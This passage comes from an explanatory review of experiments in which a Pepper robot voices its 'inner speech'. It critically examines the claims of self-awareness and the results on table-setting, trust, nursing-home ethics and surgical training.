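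Anyone can trace Pepper's statement "orange is a fruit" to its source, as they can with QuASIt's answers. A language model's account of its own reasoning can be just as clear even when it doesn't match the computation that produced the answer.

### The dispute over self-awareness

In the 2020 paper, Chella and colleagues distinguish awareness as experience, such as having sensations and images, from awareness as self-monitoring, in which an agent turns its attention to itself. They call the second kind self-awareness and try to build it. They list abilities that a robot would still need for full human self-awareness, including comparing itself with others, imagining things, thinking about its future and understanding other minds. They are bolder in their conclusion, where they expect the components of the architecture to "replicate self-awareness via inner speech in robots".

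Press coverage in 2021 went further than the researchers did. Fanatical Futurist's blog post *To create self aware robots researchers gave Pepper the robot an inner voice* (2021) anticipates self-aware robots, but this is the blogger's own speculation. Pipitone's remark in the coverage linked inner speech with "subconsciousness", an odd word for a project about self-consciousness. She may have meant something similar to the 2019 calculus, which described inner speech as an unconscious activity that triggers self-awareness. Chella talked about usefulness, and said inner speech could be annoying in many situations, such as when someone just wants a device to turn off the light.

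Manzotti, the most direct critic, co-edited the AIxPAC proceedings with Pipitone and wrote a manifesto on machine consciousness with Chella about 25 years ago. His criticism appears in a review of Chella's book, which describes the same line of research as Pipitone's papers. He accepts that the robot behaves *as if* it were talking to itself, but argues that its sentences become a dialogue only when an outside observer reads them that way. He writes that describing its actions in words does not give a robot an inner thought, just as being able to add 3 and 5 does not mean that a calculator contains the number 3. He similarly argues that in the mirror test, Pepper says it recognises "itself" but has recognised only Pepper's body. In his view, "me" is a pointing word like "here" or "now", and using it correctly does not require a self.

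He also argues that inner dialogue is a fairly recent cultural invention, since Homer's heroes attribute their decisions to the gods. This is less convincing, because in the *Iliad* both Odysseus and Hector talk to their own hearts while deciding whether to stand and fight.

The architecture partly answers Manzotti. "Orange is a fruit" makes Pepper look for an orange whether or not anybody is listening, so the sentence has a function inside the system. This supports the claim of self-monitoring, but it gives no reason to think that the robot experiences anything. Pipitone and her colleagues now largely agree with Manzotti on that point. In January 2026, four months before his review, they wrote that the robot's emotional states "do not imply subjective feelings, consciousness, or phenomenological experience". Manzotti says that Chella does not mistake Pepper's "me" for a real self. The remaining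 problem is wording, because phrases such as "conscious thoughts" and "able to experience emotions" can suggest the interpretation that the researchers reject.

A harder objection for the researchers is that a programmed inference is not self-recognition, even in the sense of self-monitoring. The researchers wrote the rule that leads from apples to oranges, the sensors supply the "my" in "my forearm", and the calculus assumes that the robot recognises itself. People's reactions to a talking robot can't show whether it recognises itself either. *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Trust and Anthropomorphic Cues in Human-Robot Cooperation* (2021) describes a user study for which the researchers simplified the loop so that every participant would hear the same lines after the same events.

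In *What robots want?*, Pipitone and Chella (2021) compared a robot with and without inner speech, but the task was setting a table. A similar comparison for the mirror test would give two robots the same facts and rules, but feed only one robot's sentences back to it as inner speech. If both recognised themselves equally well, the recognition would come from the rules and sensors, and the inner speech would only describe it.

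## Experiments with robots that think aloud

### Setting a table with one participant

For the table-setting experiment, Pipitone and Chella put a Pepper robot and one participant on opposite sides of a table in the RoboticsLab. They gave the robot the rules for an informal place setting, such as putting the napkin on the plate and the fork to its left. The participant asked for an object or said where it should go, and Pepper reached for the object on a side table. The researchers had glued plastic cutlery to sponges so that the robot could grip it.

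Pepper talked to itself in 30 trials and did not in another 30. In 20 trials of each set of 30, the researchers created a conflict. The participant made a request that broke the etiquette or asked for an object that was already on the table, or one of the robot's parts was faulty. The researchers stored the state of the table and of the robot in Pepper's memory before each trial, so it did not have to see any of this.

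The inner speech loop ran in ACT-R, which the researchers connected through a server to the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used set of programs for controlling robots. ACT-R's hearing module, the Audicon, received the robot's own sentences as well as the participant's words from speech recognition software.

The simplest example begins with the request "Give me the napkin". The Audicon picks out "give" and "napkin", and ACT-R looks up their meanings and infers that the robot must first pick the napkin up. Pepper then says, "Where is the napkin?" The Audicon processes this question as a new sound, which triggers a rule for "where" questions. The rule retrieves the reply "I did not pick it before. I can pick it now!" along with the code for the action, nap21. Pepper says that it is trying to pick up the napkin with its right arm, and a final rule makes ROS run nap21.

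All this took 29 seconds. Without inner speech, Pepper went straight from the command to the arm routine in 5 seconds. The participant found both versions easy to follow, and Pipitone and Chella accept that the commentary adds little when the request is so simple.

They used four measures, based on an international specification for collaborative robots and a UNESCO report on robot ethics:

- The robustness indicator is the number of successful trials divided by the total number of trials. A trial succeeded if Pepper started the right routine without breaking the rules, even if it then dropped the object.
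- Decision time runs from the start of a conflict to its resolution.
- Execution time runs from the participant's request to the start of the arm routine. It therefore includes the talking but not the arm movement.
- Transparency is the participant's yes-or-no judgement of whether they could trace how the robot reached its decision.

| Measure | With inner speech | Without inner speech |
|---|---|---|
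| Successful trials | 26 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Robustness indicator | 0.867 | 0.6 |
| Mean decision time | 47 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Mean execution time | 59 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Transparent trials | 28 of 30 | 12 of 30 |

Talking to itself helped Pepper succeed eight more times and added an average of 55 seconds to each request. Pipitone and Chella argue that the partner spends this time listening or answering, so it is not idle time. But someone who asked for ten objects would wait about nine minutes longer.

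The eight extra successes depend partly on the scoring. In one trial, the participant tells Pepper to put the napkin on the fork. With inner speech, Pepper says that this breaks the etiquette rules and asks, "Sorry, do you desire that?" The participant says yes, Pepper obeys, and the trial counts as a success, even though the researchers defined a trial in which the robot breaks the rules as a failure. They applied that definition to the robot without inner speech, which failed this trial whether it refused or obeyed.

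In another trial, the participant asks for a fork that is already on the table. The talking robot asks what the participant really wants, the participant asks for the glass instead, and the trial is a success. The other robot explains why it can't pick up the fork and stops, which counts as a failure.

In both trials, the robot with inner speech resolved the conflict by asking its partner a question, which is outer speech. The robot without inner speech also detected the conflicts, but it had no rule for asking about them. If the researchers had given it one, it might have done just as well in a few seconds. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of a program that both talks to itself and consults its partner over one that does neither.

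As Pipitone and Chella note, the result for transparency is less surprising, since a person who hears a robot's reasoning can follow it more easily. They also list several limits of the program, which understood only a verb, an object and a location, did not use vision and could not learn new concepts.

### Trust and the control group

In *Automation Inner Speech as an Anthropomorphic Feature Affecting Human Trust*, Geraci, D'Amico and colleagues (2021) suggested that hearing a robot's inner speech might make people trust it more, because it could make the robot easier to understand and seem more human. At the time, nobody had tested either idea. They also warned that people who trust a machine too much rely on it for things it can't do, while people who trust it too little don't use it when it would help.

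The group's first results came from 27 people who all met the talking Pepper. Their average trust score rose from 65.70 to 68.91 out of 100. The pandemic had delayed the recruitment of a control group, so *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Trust and Anthropomorphic Cues in Human-Robot Cooperation* warns that the rise might have come simply from meeting a robot. The preprint also marks a rise in likeability as statistically significant, but the *t* value is 1.40, below the roughly 2.06 needed for a sample of this size.

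In *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism* (2023), Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues added a control group. Their 51 participants were mostly engineering and psychology students in Palermo, and none had met a robot in person before. The 33 people in the experimental group heard the robot's inner and outer speech, while the 18 in the control group heard only its outer speech.

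Because of the pandemic, the participants set a virtual table on a tablet. They dragged the objects into place or chose a request for Pepper from a list. The study used a simplified loop in which a stock of sentences replaced the robot's network of concepts. Each event on the tablet triggered a sentence, which could trigger another. Pepper kept still during inner speech, while its lights turned rainbow-coloured and its voice sounded doubled. It gestured during outer speech, and its lights were white.

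In the researchers' example, a participant called Bill asks Pepper to put the knife on the wrong side of the plate. Pepper wonders aloud whether Bill doesn't know the rule or is testing it, and then asks him whether he really wants to break it. If he does, Pepper says to itself, "I don't want to disappoint him", and obeys.

Participants filled in questionnaires before the session and again 15 days after the first round. One measured trust, and another, the Godspeed questionnaire, asked for ratings from 1 to 5 on pairs of opposite adjectives. It covers anthropomorphism (how human the robot seems), animacy (how alive it seems), likeability, intelligence and safety. These are the averages for trust and for the three ratings that changed most in the experimental group:

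| Measure | Inner speech, before | Inner speech, after | Control, before | Control, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 65.58 | 74.48 | 67.78 | 76.41 |
| Animacy | 3.20 | 3.76 | 3.46 | 3.51 |
| Perceived intelligence | 3.89 | 4.18 | 4.16 | 4.02 |
| Anthropomorphism | 2.67 | 3.28 | 2.78 | 2.98 |

Trust rose by almost 9 points in both groups, so the study found no sign that inner speech increased it. Pipitone and colleagues suggest that the novelty of meeting a robot may have hidden a smaller effect. They also suggest that participants had little reason to think about trust because a virtual table involves no risk. The sample was also small and, judging by the spread of the scores, the study could have missed an increase of up to about 7 points or a decrease of up to about 6 due to inner speech.

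Perceived animacy and intelligence rose statistically significantly more with inner speech than without it (*p* = 0.02 and 0.04). The difference for anthropomorphism was not significant (*p* = 0.11). People who often talk to themselves did not react differently from people who rarely do.

There are reasons to be cautious about the two positive results. The researchers compared the groups on six measures, and neither result would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for that many tests. The control group also gave Pepper higher ratings for animacy and intelligence at the start, so its ratings had less room to rise. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, but many in the control group dropped out after the first questionnaire. Those who remained were about five years younger on average than the experimental group, and 13 of the 18 were men.

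Even if the effect is real, it may not be due to self-talk. The researchers wrote the outer speech as formal, factual feedback and the inner speech as informal personal comments, some of them ironic or sarcastic. Participants in the experimental group therefore met a robot that was friendlier, funnier and more talkative, which would probably make it seem livelier even without self-talk. Isolating the effect of self-talk would require a control robot that makes equally chatty remarks directly to the participant.

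The trust scores in the preprint and the journal article are also hard to reconcile. The average score after the session was 68.91 for the first 27 people and 74.48 for the final group of 33. If the 33 include the 27, the other six must have averaged more than 99 out of 100. Perhaps the researchers rescored the questionnaire or replaced some participants. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison with the control group, provided they scored both groups in the same way.

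### Practical wisdom in a nursing home

Later work moved from what people think of the robot to what they notice about another person. It grew out of a collaboration with John Sullins, a philosopher at Sonoma State University in California, on artificial phronesis, or practical wisdom in machines. In *Artificial Phronesis and the Social Robot*, Sullins describes phronesis as skill in handling the ethics of social situations, which most people have but need practice to master. He thinks social robots will not find a place in daily life unless their designers can build some version of it.

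This is a demanding goal for a robot that runs on hand-written rules. In *Artificial consciousness*, Chella (2023) agrees with Aristotle that wisdom cannot be reduced to rules. A wise machine would have to understand who is involved and what is at stake, improvise in unfamiliar situations and revise its behaviour afterwards. The table-setting Pepper had only the knowledge its designers gave it.

The experiments aim more modestly to help the human partner judge well. In *Competent moral reasoning in robot applications*, Chella, Pipitone and Sullins (2024) predicted that a team would act more ethically if the machine shared its reasoning with the person. They also expected this to increase "warranted" trust, a qualification that takes account of Geraci and colleagues' warning about trusting a machine too much. In *Ethical Implications of Robot Inner Speech*, Sullins says that the robot's inner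 dialogue is mainly for the user's benefit. In the architecture papers, by contrast, the loop is part of how the robot reasons.

In *Unlocking practical wisdom through the inner voice of robots*, Pipitone, Seidita and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with a virtual game. An article about the study on a Springer Nature website, *The Thinking Robot inspires practical wisdom in Humans*, describes the set-up. In the game, a nursing home is holding an important lunch. The participant sets a place for a resident with Alzheimer's disease, while the robot sets one for someone without special needs. One group played alongside a robot that thought aloud, and a control group alongside an ordinary one. Both groups answered a questionnaire afterwards.

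According to the article, people who heard the robot's reasoning were more aware of the right choices for the resident and showed more empathy, even if they had no experience of caring for others. The article gives no scores or number of participants. Pipitone and colleagues call the results preliminary.

The control group makes this a better test than a before-and-after comparison. But participants answered the questionnaire only after the game, so the comparison depends on the two groups having been equally attentive and empathetic beforehand, which is a strong assumption if the groups were small.

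What the robot said also matters. If it mentioned the needs of people with dementia, participants could have made better choices by following a hint, as they might after reading a leaflet. This would still be useful in a nursing home, but taking good advice isn't the same as exercising practical wisdom. The case for phronesis would be much stronger if the robot talked only about its own diner and participants then thought harder about theirs.

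The article also states that people tend to trust a thinking robot more, which the controlled study did not find. *Inner Speech for Ethics by Design* (Pipitone, Chella and De Caro, 2026) repeats the claim, stating that inner speech improves trust by making an agent's motives easier to understand. The paper also returns to the aim of building practical wisdom into the machine. It outlines an architecture that would refine its moral judgement through experience, and would therefore need to be able to learn, which the 2021 program could not do.

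### Preparing for surgery

In *The robot and the nurse prepare for surgery*, Pipitone, Cataldo and colleagues (2025) chose a task where mistakes matter more than in setting a table for lunch. Before an operation, a nurse lays out the instruments so that the surgeon can reach them quickly, with those needed first closest to the patient. Pepper taught people to do this for operations on blood vessels, using a virtual instrument table on a tablet.

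The two participants were a vascular surgeon and a person with no medical background, and the researchers recruited both through personal contacts. No nurse took part, despite the title.

This time the robot used the inner speech loop itself instead of a stock of sentences. The researchers interviewed a vascular surgeon, consulted surgical manuals and put the information into an ontology. When a participant touches the suture scissors on the tablet, the loop retrieves their purpose, their place on the table and the stage of the operation at which the surgeon uses them. Pepper says this aloud and takes the sentence back in as input. The word "suture" then leads to a remark that the patient has stitches, and "stitches" leads to one about sewing wounds. Pepper also comments on whether the participant has put an instrument in the right place.

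Each participant had one lesson with inner speech and then one without it, on a different operation. In the second lesson, Pepper only answered questions and moved instruments on request. The participants then rated the lessons on a scale from 0 to 5:

| Measure | Surgeon, with / without | Non-expert, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 5 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| Trust | 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| Reassurance | 4 / 2 | 4 / 2 |
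| Learning | 4 / 3 | 4 / 2 |
| Reinforcement of learning | 4 / 3 | 5 / 2 |

The lesson with inner speech scored higher on every measure, and the non-expert reported a larger benefit for learning than the surgeon, who presumably had less to learn. But that lesson always came first, when the robot was new to the participant. It was also the only lesson that included unprompted facts about the instruments and feedback on where the participant put them, which most students would prefer to have.

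The questionnaire makes the ratings harder to interpret. Participants answered whether the first session was better than the second, for example whether they trusted the robot more in the first. It is unclear how these answers produced a separate score for each session. The trust question also counted towards both trust and reassurance, so the two measures are not independent.

After the lessons, Pepper showed the participants instruments and asked them to put each one in its place. The researchers used this task only to make participants aware of what they knew, although it could have measured their learning objectively. The learning scores are therefore based on the participants' own impressions.

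Pipitone and colleagues describe the study as a pilot and say that two people are too few for general conclusions. They are less careful about the earlier research, citing the preprint as evidence that inner speech increases trust even though its study had no control group. Corvaia makes a stronger claim in her thesis, writing that the surgery findings "demonstrate that inner speech retains its effectiveness" in high-stakes settings. Two people's opinions can't demonstrate that, and the stakes were low because there was no patient and a researcher was always in the room. The participants said the researcher's presence reassured them.

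### What each design can show

The 2021 experiment had only one participant, but this matters less for most of its measures because they concern the robot. Whether Pepper starts a routine, and after how many seconds, depends largely on its rules. Another person who gave the same commands and answers would probably have seen much the same behaviour. Transparency, however, depends on the listener. The sixty trials record one person's opinion in detail, but they don't show whether anyone else would agree.

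The researchers needed a group of participants to learn how people in general react, and the trust study shows why they also needed a control group. The preprint reported higher trust after a session with the talking robot, but once there was a second group, people who never heard the inner speech gained just as much trust. The surgery pilot can't rule out a similar effect, because nobody took the lessons in the opposite order.

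The nursing-home game is more ambitious because it examines how people treat someone else as well as what they think of Pepper. With enough participants, it could show that hearing a robot's reasoning makes people more considerate during the game. But if phronesis is a skill that takes practice, as Sullins says, one session can't show that anybody has become wiser. To test that, the researchers would have to bring the participants back weeks later and give them a different person to care for, without the robot.
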